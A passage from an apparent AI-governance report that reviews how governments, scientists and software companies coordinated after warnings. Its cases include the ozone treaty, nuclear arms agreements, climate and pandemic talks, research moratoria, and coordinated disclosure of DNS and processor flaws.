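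The countries negotiating the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut CFCs in stages. Richer members would freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little could wait ten years longer. To take effect, the protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. A few big consumers could therefore have blocked it, but they ratified in time for it to take effect on the earliest possible date.

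The stages gave companies time to develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research in the early 1980s because CFCs were cheaper, and in 1986 it estimated that substitutes would take about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some accounts say it already had profitable substitutes, which overstates how ready they were. Companies couldn't yet comply, but they could see how they would. American producers had also come to support international limits by then, partly because they feared that the United States would otherwise restrict them alone.

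The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly for countries to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them too. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy or sell CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended this kind of incentive.

China and India still had little reason to join, because they wanted refrigerators for large populations and richer countries had caused most of the problem. In the 1987 text, countries promised help in general terms but set up no fund. Members created one in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined the agreement in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*.

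Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention and planned the Montreal Protocol before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, so the discovery can't fully explain the deal, as a popular story claims. During the negotiations, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, unusual winds or solar activity had caused the hole. An American-led team flew aircraft into it in August and September 1987 and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. The team announced its first findings about two weeks after governments adopted the protocol.

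Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and relied on forecasts of global ozone loss. As a diplomat, he had some reason to give diplomacy the credit. The Antarctic ozone hole was also in the news throughout the talks, which probably made the public and some politicians more willing to accept costs and so helped the negotiators reach a stronger deal in 1987. But the hole didn't start the process, and the negotiators didn't use it to decide how much to cut.

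The ozone hole had a clearer effect after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 a large scientific review reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 members replaced the protocol's 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 richer members brought their deadline forward to 1996. These changes were essential because a 50 per cent cut would have let chlorine keep building up in the atmosphere.

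The Montreal Protocol came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and the hole had begun to form by about 1980, several years before anyone reported it. To prevent it, governments would have had to cut CFCs worldwide soon after 1974, when the idea that CFCs destroy ozone was still a hypothesis. The evidence that persuaded most governments came after it was too late to prevent the hole. But the protocol was in time to prevent a much larger loss of ozone over the rest of the world, where the damage was building up slowly.

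The ozone layer over the Antarctic has been recovering for about a quarter of a century. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances there peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment it cites, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

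The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Weather increased ozone loss in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, considers the long-term recovery still on track. However, emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, together with space debris, could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

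### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two governments came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes President Kennedy's estimate that there was at least a one-in-three chance the crisis would lead to nuclear war.

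Within ten months, the two governments had opened a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test.

| Date | Event | Time from the end of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| March 1954 | Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test leads to calls for a ban | 8 years before |
| October 1958 | United States, Britain and Soviet Union begin formal talks on a test ban | 4 years before |
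| April 1962 | United States proposes rapid communications between heads of government | 6 months before |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain propose a ban that allows underground tests | 2 months before |
| 28 October 1962 | Khrushchev agrees to remove the missiles | |
| 20 June 1963 | United States and Soviet Union sign the hotline agreement | 8 months after |
| 5 August 1963 | Three governments sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months after |
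| 30 August 1963 | Hotline starts working | 10 months after |
| 10 October 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty enters into force | 11 months after |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a response to a problem the leaders had just experienced. During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages could take hours to send, decode and translate, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The new link used teleprinters connected by cable, with a radio connection as a backup. It was cheap, both sides wanted it, and neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Like the warning treaty after Chernobyl, it solved what was almost purely a coordination problem.

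The three governments had been negotiating a test ban for four years before the crisis, and their main dispute was over inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air fairly reliably, but they couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev feared spying and offered two or three visits a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

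The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a nuclear test ban in July 1963 by leaving out underground tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and each country can use its own instruments to check that the others comply. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in only 11 days because the Americans and British had proposed a similar draft the previous August. The Soviet Union had rejected that draft, so the delay was not due to the lack of a text.

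The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to compromise, but it wasn't their only reason. Radioactive fallout alarmed many people, especially after the large tests of 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which wanted a bomb of its own. The effect of the crisis is hard to separate from these other pressures.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't stop the development of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963, but did so underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty came too late for people who had already been exposed to fallout, but it prevented much of the exposure that would have followed.

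The two leaders ended the crisis itself in less than two weeks through an improvised bargain that relied on neither agreement. The Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. The bargain is better evidence against Bostrom than either agreement, because rivals cooperated before the harm occurred, without a plan ready. But only two leaders had to agree, they could act without asking their legislatures, and the United States could watch the missiles leave from the air. Kennedy's estimate of the odds also suggests they might easily have failed.

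The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when each worried that the other might enter the fighting.

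## Agreements that came late or failed

The hotline and the partial test ban were modest agreements between governments that had already failed to reach a far more ambitious one. In 1946, when only one country had the bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting all atomic energy under international control. Governments have also spent decades negotiating over climate change and years over pandemics. Governments recognised the danger in all three cases, so ignorance can't explain why the agreements came late, did little or never came at all.

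### The attempt to control atomic energy

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, every government knew what atomic weapons could do. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the American government's wartime science, had worried about an arms race even earlier. In September 1944 they advised that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

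| Date | Event | Time from the bombing of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant recommend international agreements | 10 months before |
| 6 August 1945 | United States bombs Hiroshima | |
| January 1946 | UN sets up an Atomic Energy Commission | 5 months after |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report | 7 months after |
| 14 June 1946 | United States presents the Baruch Plan | 10 months after |
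| 19 June 1946 | Soviet Union makes a counter-proposal | 10 months after |
| 30 December 1946 | Commission approves the American plan, 10 votes to 0 | 17 months after |
| June 1948 | Soviet Union vetoes the plan in the Security Council | 2 years 10 months after |
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 4 years after |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency begins work | 12 years after |
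| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 23 years after |
| 5 March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force | 24 years 7 months after |

An agreement to stop a second country from getting the bomb had to come within four years of the first American test, though nobody knew that at the time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

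The first detailed plan took its name from Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, did much of the thinking behind it. The group doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because countries can use the same materials and plants to produce electricity or bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant.

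Under this plan, inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a government intended. If a country opened its own uranium mine or seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would know it was probably trying to build a bomb, and they would have time to respond before it had one.

The report included nothing about punishing violators. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, this was to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN, and Baruch insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

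Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Countries would have to destroy their existing bombs within three months of ratification, according to a later American summary published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control.

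The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would work in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. Until then, foreign inspectors would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States kept the world's only atomic bombs. The Soviets also feared that a UN majority friendly to Washington would decide when each stage was complete.

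Gromyko's plan reversed the order, requiring the United States to destroy its bombs first in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. More than three years into the talks, a delegate still complained in the General Assembly that the proposed Soviet ban lacked "effective means of enforcing such prohibition", according to a United Nations record.

The veto caused a second dispute. Baruch thought a treaty would be worthless if a violator could block its own punishment. The Soviet Union had few allies at the UN, and only its veto stopped the others from outvoting it. The veto may have made little practical difference, because punishing a great power for building bombs could have meant war however the Security Council voted.

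By December 1946 Baruch wanted a decision. Time magazine reported that when Gromyko asked for time to consider, Baruch gave him three days. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked this inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown. Baruch then accepted a Canadian compromise, and on 20 December the commission approved the plan in principle. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) describes Gromyko's dramatic withdrawal from the discussion.

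In the final vote on 30 December, ten countries supported the plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The New York Herald Tribune called the result a "historic agreement" in a report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks dragged on until June 1948, when the US State Department told its delegation what to do after a Soviet veto and described a Soviet vote in favour as unlikely. The Soviet Union cast its veto that month.

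### Whether more time would have helped

Baruch's critics could say that he rushed the talks. He demanded an answer within days on a plan that would have put foreign officials in charge of Soviet mines, and even close allies wanted to go more slowly. Moscow also changed its position later, accepting regular inspections of declared plants in 1947 and proposing in 1948 that the ban and the controls take effect together, instead of the ban coming first. Most other governments still thought the inspections too weak.

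The opposing view is that Stalin wanted a bomb more than he wanted an agreement. In August 1945, he had ordered an all-out effort to build one. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, although they did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

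American support for control was also shaky. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech, and in August 1946 Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets, even with Britain. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that radical schemes to control dangerous technologies can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

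A few more months in 1946 would probably have made little difference, because the parties didn't settle either dispute in the more than two and a half years between the commission's vote and the Soviet test. An earlier start might have helped more. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, and they refused. An approach then might have caused less suspicion. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and he might have seen an offer of talks as an attempt to stop him catching up.

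### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich points out that the first international nuclear authority took over a decade to build, and calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima led governments to control nuclear technology. Many early officials thought they couldn't stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a narrower aim than the Baruch Plan. It accepted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had already tested a bomb. Every other member promised not to acquire one and agreed to let inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants. In return, all members promised to pursue disarmament talks in good faith, and those without weapons kept their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

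The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb and neither had to give up its own. It still took ten years from Ireland's first proposal in 1958, more than three times the average for multilateral agreements in the data Guest used. One obstacle was that the Soviet Union refused to accept West Germany sharing control of nuclear weapons within NATO.

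The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came far too late to keep nuclear weapons to one country, but it may have been in time to stop them from spreading to dozens. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances deserve some of the credit because they gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

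### Climate change

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Governments set up a scientific panel the same year to assess the evidence.

| Year | What governments did | World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
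| 1988 | Set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | About 22 |
| 1992 | Signed the UN climate convention | About 22.5 |
| 1997 | Adopted the Kyoto Protocol | About 24 |
| 2005 | Kyoto Protocol entered into force | About 30 |
| 2015 | Adopted the Paris Agreement | About 35 |

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels barely rose between 1988 and 1992, partly because the economies of the Soviet bloc were collapsing. By 2025 they had reached about 38 billion tonnes. People have released more than half of all fossil-fuel carbon dioxide since governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

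The 1992 convention committed countries to preventing dangerous warming but set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol required richer countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no targets for developing countries. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted them. The United States signed the protocol anyway, and no president sent it to the Senate. In Putnam's terms, the agreement that other countries would accept lay outside the American win-set.

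The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough richer countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States produced over a third of those emissions, so once it refused to ratify, Russia could block the treaty. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, which Russia wanted. The protocol took effect more than seven years after it was adopted.

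The richer countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their emissions targets as a group, with the help of emissions credits and the Soviet economic collapse. World emissions still rose by almost half between 1997 and 2015, because most of the growth was in countries without targets.

The Paris Agreement entered into force in less than 11 months, largely because each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the response to climate change has been weak partly because interests diverge and it is difficult to get support for expensive measures.

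Late measures against climate change still prevent some of the harm, because each year's emissions add to the warming. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN projected more than 3 °C of warming by 2100. It now projects about 2.8 °C under current policies. Cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of this improvement.

More warning would probably not have changed much, since governments already had decades of it. Cuts were expensive at first, and countries would have had to pay for them immediately, while much of the benefit would go to other countries or to people not yet born. Clean energy has become much cheaper since 1988, so the same treaty would be easier to accept now. But if Bostrom's "worse global warming" were real, the solution might not become cheap in time.

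### SARS and the rules for reporting outbreaks

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002. The Chinese government did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The international rules then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Health authorities stopped the SARS outbreak by July 2003, within four months of WHO's global alert, mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The disease had killed 774 people. In May 2005, 26 months after the alert, WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations. Countries now have to report any event that may be an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and declare an emergency itself.

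WHO's members had begun revising the regulations in 1995, so SARS sped up work that was already under way, much as Chernobyl did. The revised regulations also avoided the usual wait for ratification, because under WHO's constitution health regulations bind every member that doesn't opt out by a deadline. They took effect in June 2007.

### The alarm of January 2020

The new regulations faced their hardest test when WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China.

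WHO's members later asked for an independent review. The panel, led by the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, found that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, on 22 January. It was more critical of how governments responded afterwards. Most spent February waiting to see how the outbreak developed, and many acted only when their hospitals were filling up. By 11 March WHO had counted 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

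Governments already had an institution, a set of binding rules and an official alarm, so they didn't need to negotiate anything during those weeks. But the alarm didn't oblige them to start testing, buy protective equipment or prepare hospitals. Each government had to decide for itself whether to do these things, and governments lost the time by hesitating.

Governments had no plan for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, so they improvised a scheme called COVAX to distribute them worldwide, while richer countries bought most of the early doses for themselves. Chatham House describes the global response as "reactive improvisation" and cites estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths.

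### The unfinished pandemic agreement

WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty on future pandemics. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. To reach agreement, they postponed the central dispute, which concerns a system called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing.

Under the planned exchange, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence, and countries that share would get access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Members planned to write the details into an annex by May 2026. They missed that deadline too, and countries can't start ratifying the agreement until the annex is complete, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026).

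Many developing countries fear that they will hand over virus samples and then wait for vaccines, as they did during Covid-19. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Algeria, speaking for the African countries, called access and benefits "two inseparable pillars on an equal footing". The African group wants countries or regions to keep control of samples and data. A manufacturer would get them only after accepting a data agreement and signing a contract with WHO to share the benefits.

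Some negotiators think companies could get the genetic sequence elsewhere without accepting such terms. Pakistan replied that countries would share faster if they could trace how others used the data and see what they got in return.

Neither side loses much by waiting another month unless a pandemic begins, so the dispute resembles the slow version of the war of attrition. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations at the September 2026 talks agreed they had no reason to rush because the stakes were so high. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had concluded the opposite in July, saying, "The next pandemic will not wait."

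A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a deal. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members have scheduled more rounds for January, February and March, and want the annex ready for their assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the alarm. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

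The United States is no longer part of this effort, having completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the organisation's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. 1News' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that American officials acknowledged they hadn't decided how to replace lost data from other countries that could give early warning of an outbreak.

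In September 2026 the United States and the European Union both declined to support a UN declaration on pandemics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, EU reject UN General Assembly internation pandemic collaboration treaty*. The declaration had no legal force, but the EU objected to its wording on sharing technology, and the Trump administration objected to what it called "divisive ideologies". The General Assembly adopted the declaration a few weeks later.

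A less ambitious change went faster. In 2024 WHO's members amended the existing health regulations, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments, but they took effect in September 2025 for every country that hadn't.

### Five conditions for a quick agreement

Writers on AI governance have looked at some of these cases and proposed five conditions under which a warning shot tends to produce an international agreement:

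- an institution with the right expertise can already bring governments together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' political interests are aligned;
- a workable solution is ready.

The table applies them to the cases in this section and the previous one. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Result |
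|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl: warning and help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in 5 months |
| Chernobyl: reactor safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty after 8 years |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Voluntary guidelines |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Non-binding declaration after 4 years |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty in 28 months |
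| Cuban missile crisis | Partly | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline and test ban in 8 to 9 months |
| Atomic control after 1945 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No agreement |
| Spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s | Yes | Yes | Threatened | Mostly | Yes | Treaty 10 years after the first proposal |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Treaties, but emissions kept rising |
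| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | New rules in 26 months |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement incomplete after nearly 7 years |

An existing institution saves time. The IAEA could call experts together within weeks of the Chernobyl accident, and WHO was already revising its rules when SARS appeared. But institutions also existed in nearly all the cases that went badly. The IAEA, for example, produced two treaties in five months and still couldn't get its members to agree on binding safety standards.

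Governments can agree on a response before they know what caused the danger. Diplomats finished the Chernobyl drafts before Soviet specialists had explained the accident, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The quarrel over Covid-19's origin damaged relations between the United States and China, and Chatham House considers it one reason that cooperation failed. But that quarrel has little to do with the dispute over the annex, which is about vaccines.

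The lack of cross-border harm helps explain why Three Mile Island led to no treaty. Cross-border harm can't explain the other cases, since climate change and Covid-19 harmed almost every country and agreements still came late or failed, while the Cuban missile crisis led to two agreements without becoming a war.

A ready solution fits the results better, though the Soviet Union at first rejected a test ban much like the one it later signed.

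Alignment between governments' interests is the only condition that was missing from all six disappointing cases and at least partly present in the other five. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because often the best sign that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement. To use this condition to predict an outcome, we would have to judge their interests beforehand.

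One possible reason some agreements came late or failed is how much they required governments to give up. After Chernobyl, promising to warn neighbouring countries of an accident required much less of governments than accepting binding safety standards. Both proposals followed the same accident and went through the same agency, so this difference is a good candidate for explaining their different results. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also required little of either government. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to give up its secrecy and its chance of building any.

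Cost isn't fixed, however. Through the Montreal Protocol's trade measures and its later fund, negotiators created some of the alignment themselves.

Chatham House has a rival list of four factors: how people frame a crisis, who has the authority to act, whether there are established channels for coordination, and whether incentives are aligned. Authority is the main addition to the earlier list. Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the missile crisis themselves, whereas American negotiators at Kyoto needed approval from a Senate that had already said no. Chatham House's example of a successful response is the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers they already had. All the major economies faced failing banks at the same time, so they had similar reasons to act.

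### How much a few famous cases can prove

The eleven cases in the table provide less evidence than eleven independent cases would. Four concern nuclear power accidents, including two about the same accident, and the people who negotiated later agreements knew about earlier ones.

The five conditions came mainly from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone and Covid-19, so they should be expected to fit those cases. The cases were chosen partly because they are well documented and often discussed. Atomic control and climate change are somewhat fairer tests, but anyone filling in the table already knows how they ended. Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, far more than there are cases, so several explanations could fit the results equally well.

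A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Rivals signed agreements within months of Chernobyl and the missile crisis, so Bostrom's holdouts don't always cause long delays. Governments failed to agree on atomic control despite a terrifying demonstration, a detailed plan and four years to negotiate, so those aren't always enough. During Covid-19, governments lost the most valuable weeks after a standing institution had raised the alarm.

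These cases can't show how often improvised cooperation succeeds. To find out, researchers would need a list of dangers chosen without regard to how governments responded, including those that never led to talks and that few people remember.

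## Cooperation without treaties among scientists and companies

All the agreements described so far needed governments, but some of the best evidence against Bostrom's scepticism comes from much smaller groups that acted without a treaty and often without a law. Biologists have stopped their own experiments for fear of an accident, and rival software companies have kept a flaw secret for months while they all prepared fixes. These groups usually took the first step quickly, but full protection took much longer and in several cases was never achieved.

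### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. At a conference in June 1973, some of them worried that this could create dangerous new bacteria, and they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. He had already postponed his own experiment, which would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

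In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the halt. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. For riskier experiments, scientists would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

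The whole process took three years, about as long as the average multilateral agreement in the data Guest used. This slowness did little harm because scientists had put off the most worrying experiments in the meantime.

Asilomar shows that scientists can halt their own experiments, but not that the halt prevented a disaster. The experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

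The next well-known pause concerned bird flu. The H5N1 virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had done something similar.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this work for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss the risks. Sixty days was too short for governments to decide on safety rules, so the pause lasted just over a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, those who depended on American funding still had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.

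Meanwhile, to prevent misuse, a US advisory board recommended that journals publish the two studies without the details needed to repeat them. Health officials and vaccine researchers would still have had access to the full versions. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified, and experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that they couldn't build one quickly. Although the scientists had stopped the experiments, both papers came out in full that year.

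The most recent warning came much further ahead of the danger. Many molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria.

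The scientists thought nobody could build such a bacterium for at least a decade. They asked other researchers not to try to build one and asked funders not to pay for the work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

Scientists continued the discussion in 2025 at meetings in Paris and Manchester. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and the US National Academies began to study the subject. None of these efforts binds laboratories. Researchers broadly agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the steps leading up to one. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help companies make long-lasting drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

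Giving up mirror bacteria is easy today because hardly anyone is working on them. It would be harder once companies were selling drugs that relied on similar methods. Governments and funders have a long time to act on the warning, but they have good reason to act early.

### Repairing flaws in secret

Software engineers handle dangerous flaws through a custom called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes the details. Coordination is much harder when the same flaw affects many companies, because the first company to release a repair may reveal the flaw to attackers before the others have repaired it.

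Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, faced this problem in early 2008. He had found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Companies and internet providers run servers that look up these addresses and store the answers. Kaminsky found that an attacker could plant a false answer on one of these servers in seconds and send everyone who used it to a fake website, such as a copy of their bank's.

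A server attached a number between 0 and 65,535 to each question it sent, and accepted the first reply with the same number. An attacker could send fake replies and try to guess the number, but one who failed usually had to wait until the stored answer expired. Kaminsky avoided this wait by asking for one made-up address after another at the same bank. Each question gave the attacker another chance, and a single correct guess let the attacker take over the bank's real address as well.

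On 31 March 2008, 16 engineers met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters to choose a repair. They decided that servers should also send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels. An attacker would then have to guess both numbers, which raised the possible combinations from about 65,000 to about 4 billion. One programmer had already been using this method in his own software for years. Attackers also couldn't easily work out Kaminsky's trick from the repair.

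Microsoft, Cisco and many other suppliers released their patches together on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about a month. Several doubted that he had found anything new, and two of them changed their minds only after he briefed them by phone. On 21 July another researcher guessed most of how the flaw worked, and a security firm that knew the details published them by mistake. Programs that exploited the flaw appeared within days.

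The secret had lasted less than two weeks after the repair came out. Sixteen engineers had been able to agree on what to do, but thousands of administrators then had to install the repair. In the first few days after its release, 86 per cent of the servers that people tested on Kaminsky's website were vulnerable. By late July the figure was still 52 per cent, and a survey that autumn found that about a quarter of servers lacked the repair.

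Meltdown and Spectre were harder to repair because they were flaws in the design of computer processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and carries them out early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can use them to work out passwords and other secrets.

A Google researcher reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later. Some of the repairs had to go into Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public, and outsiders noticed the unusual changes. After a news site reported on the changes, the companies announced the flaws on 3 January.

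Intel hadn't told the US government's cybersecurity agency about the flaws, and the agency learned of them from the news. Some smaller cloud companies and operating-system developers had no warning either, so they started repairs when attackers could already read about the flaws. Intel's repair made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company told customers to stop installing it.

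Software updates dealt with Meltdown fairly well, though they slowed some computers down. Spectre has no single fix. Chip makers had to change their designs, which takes years, and researchers kept finding new variants.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

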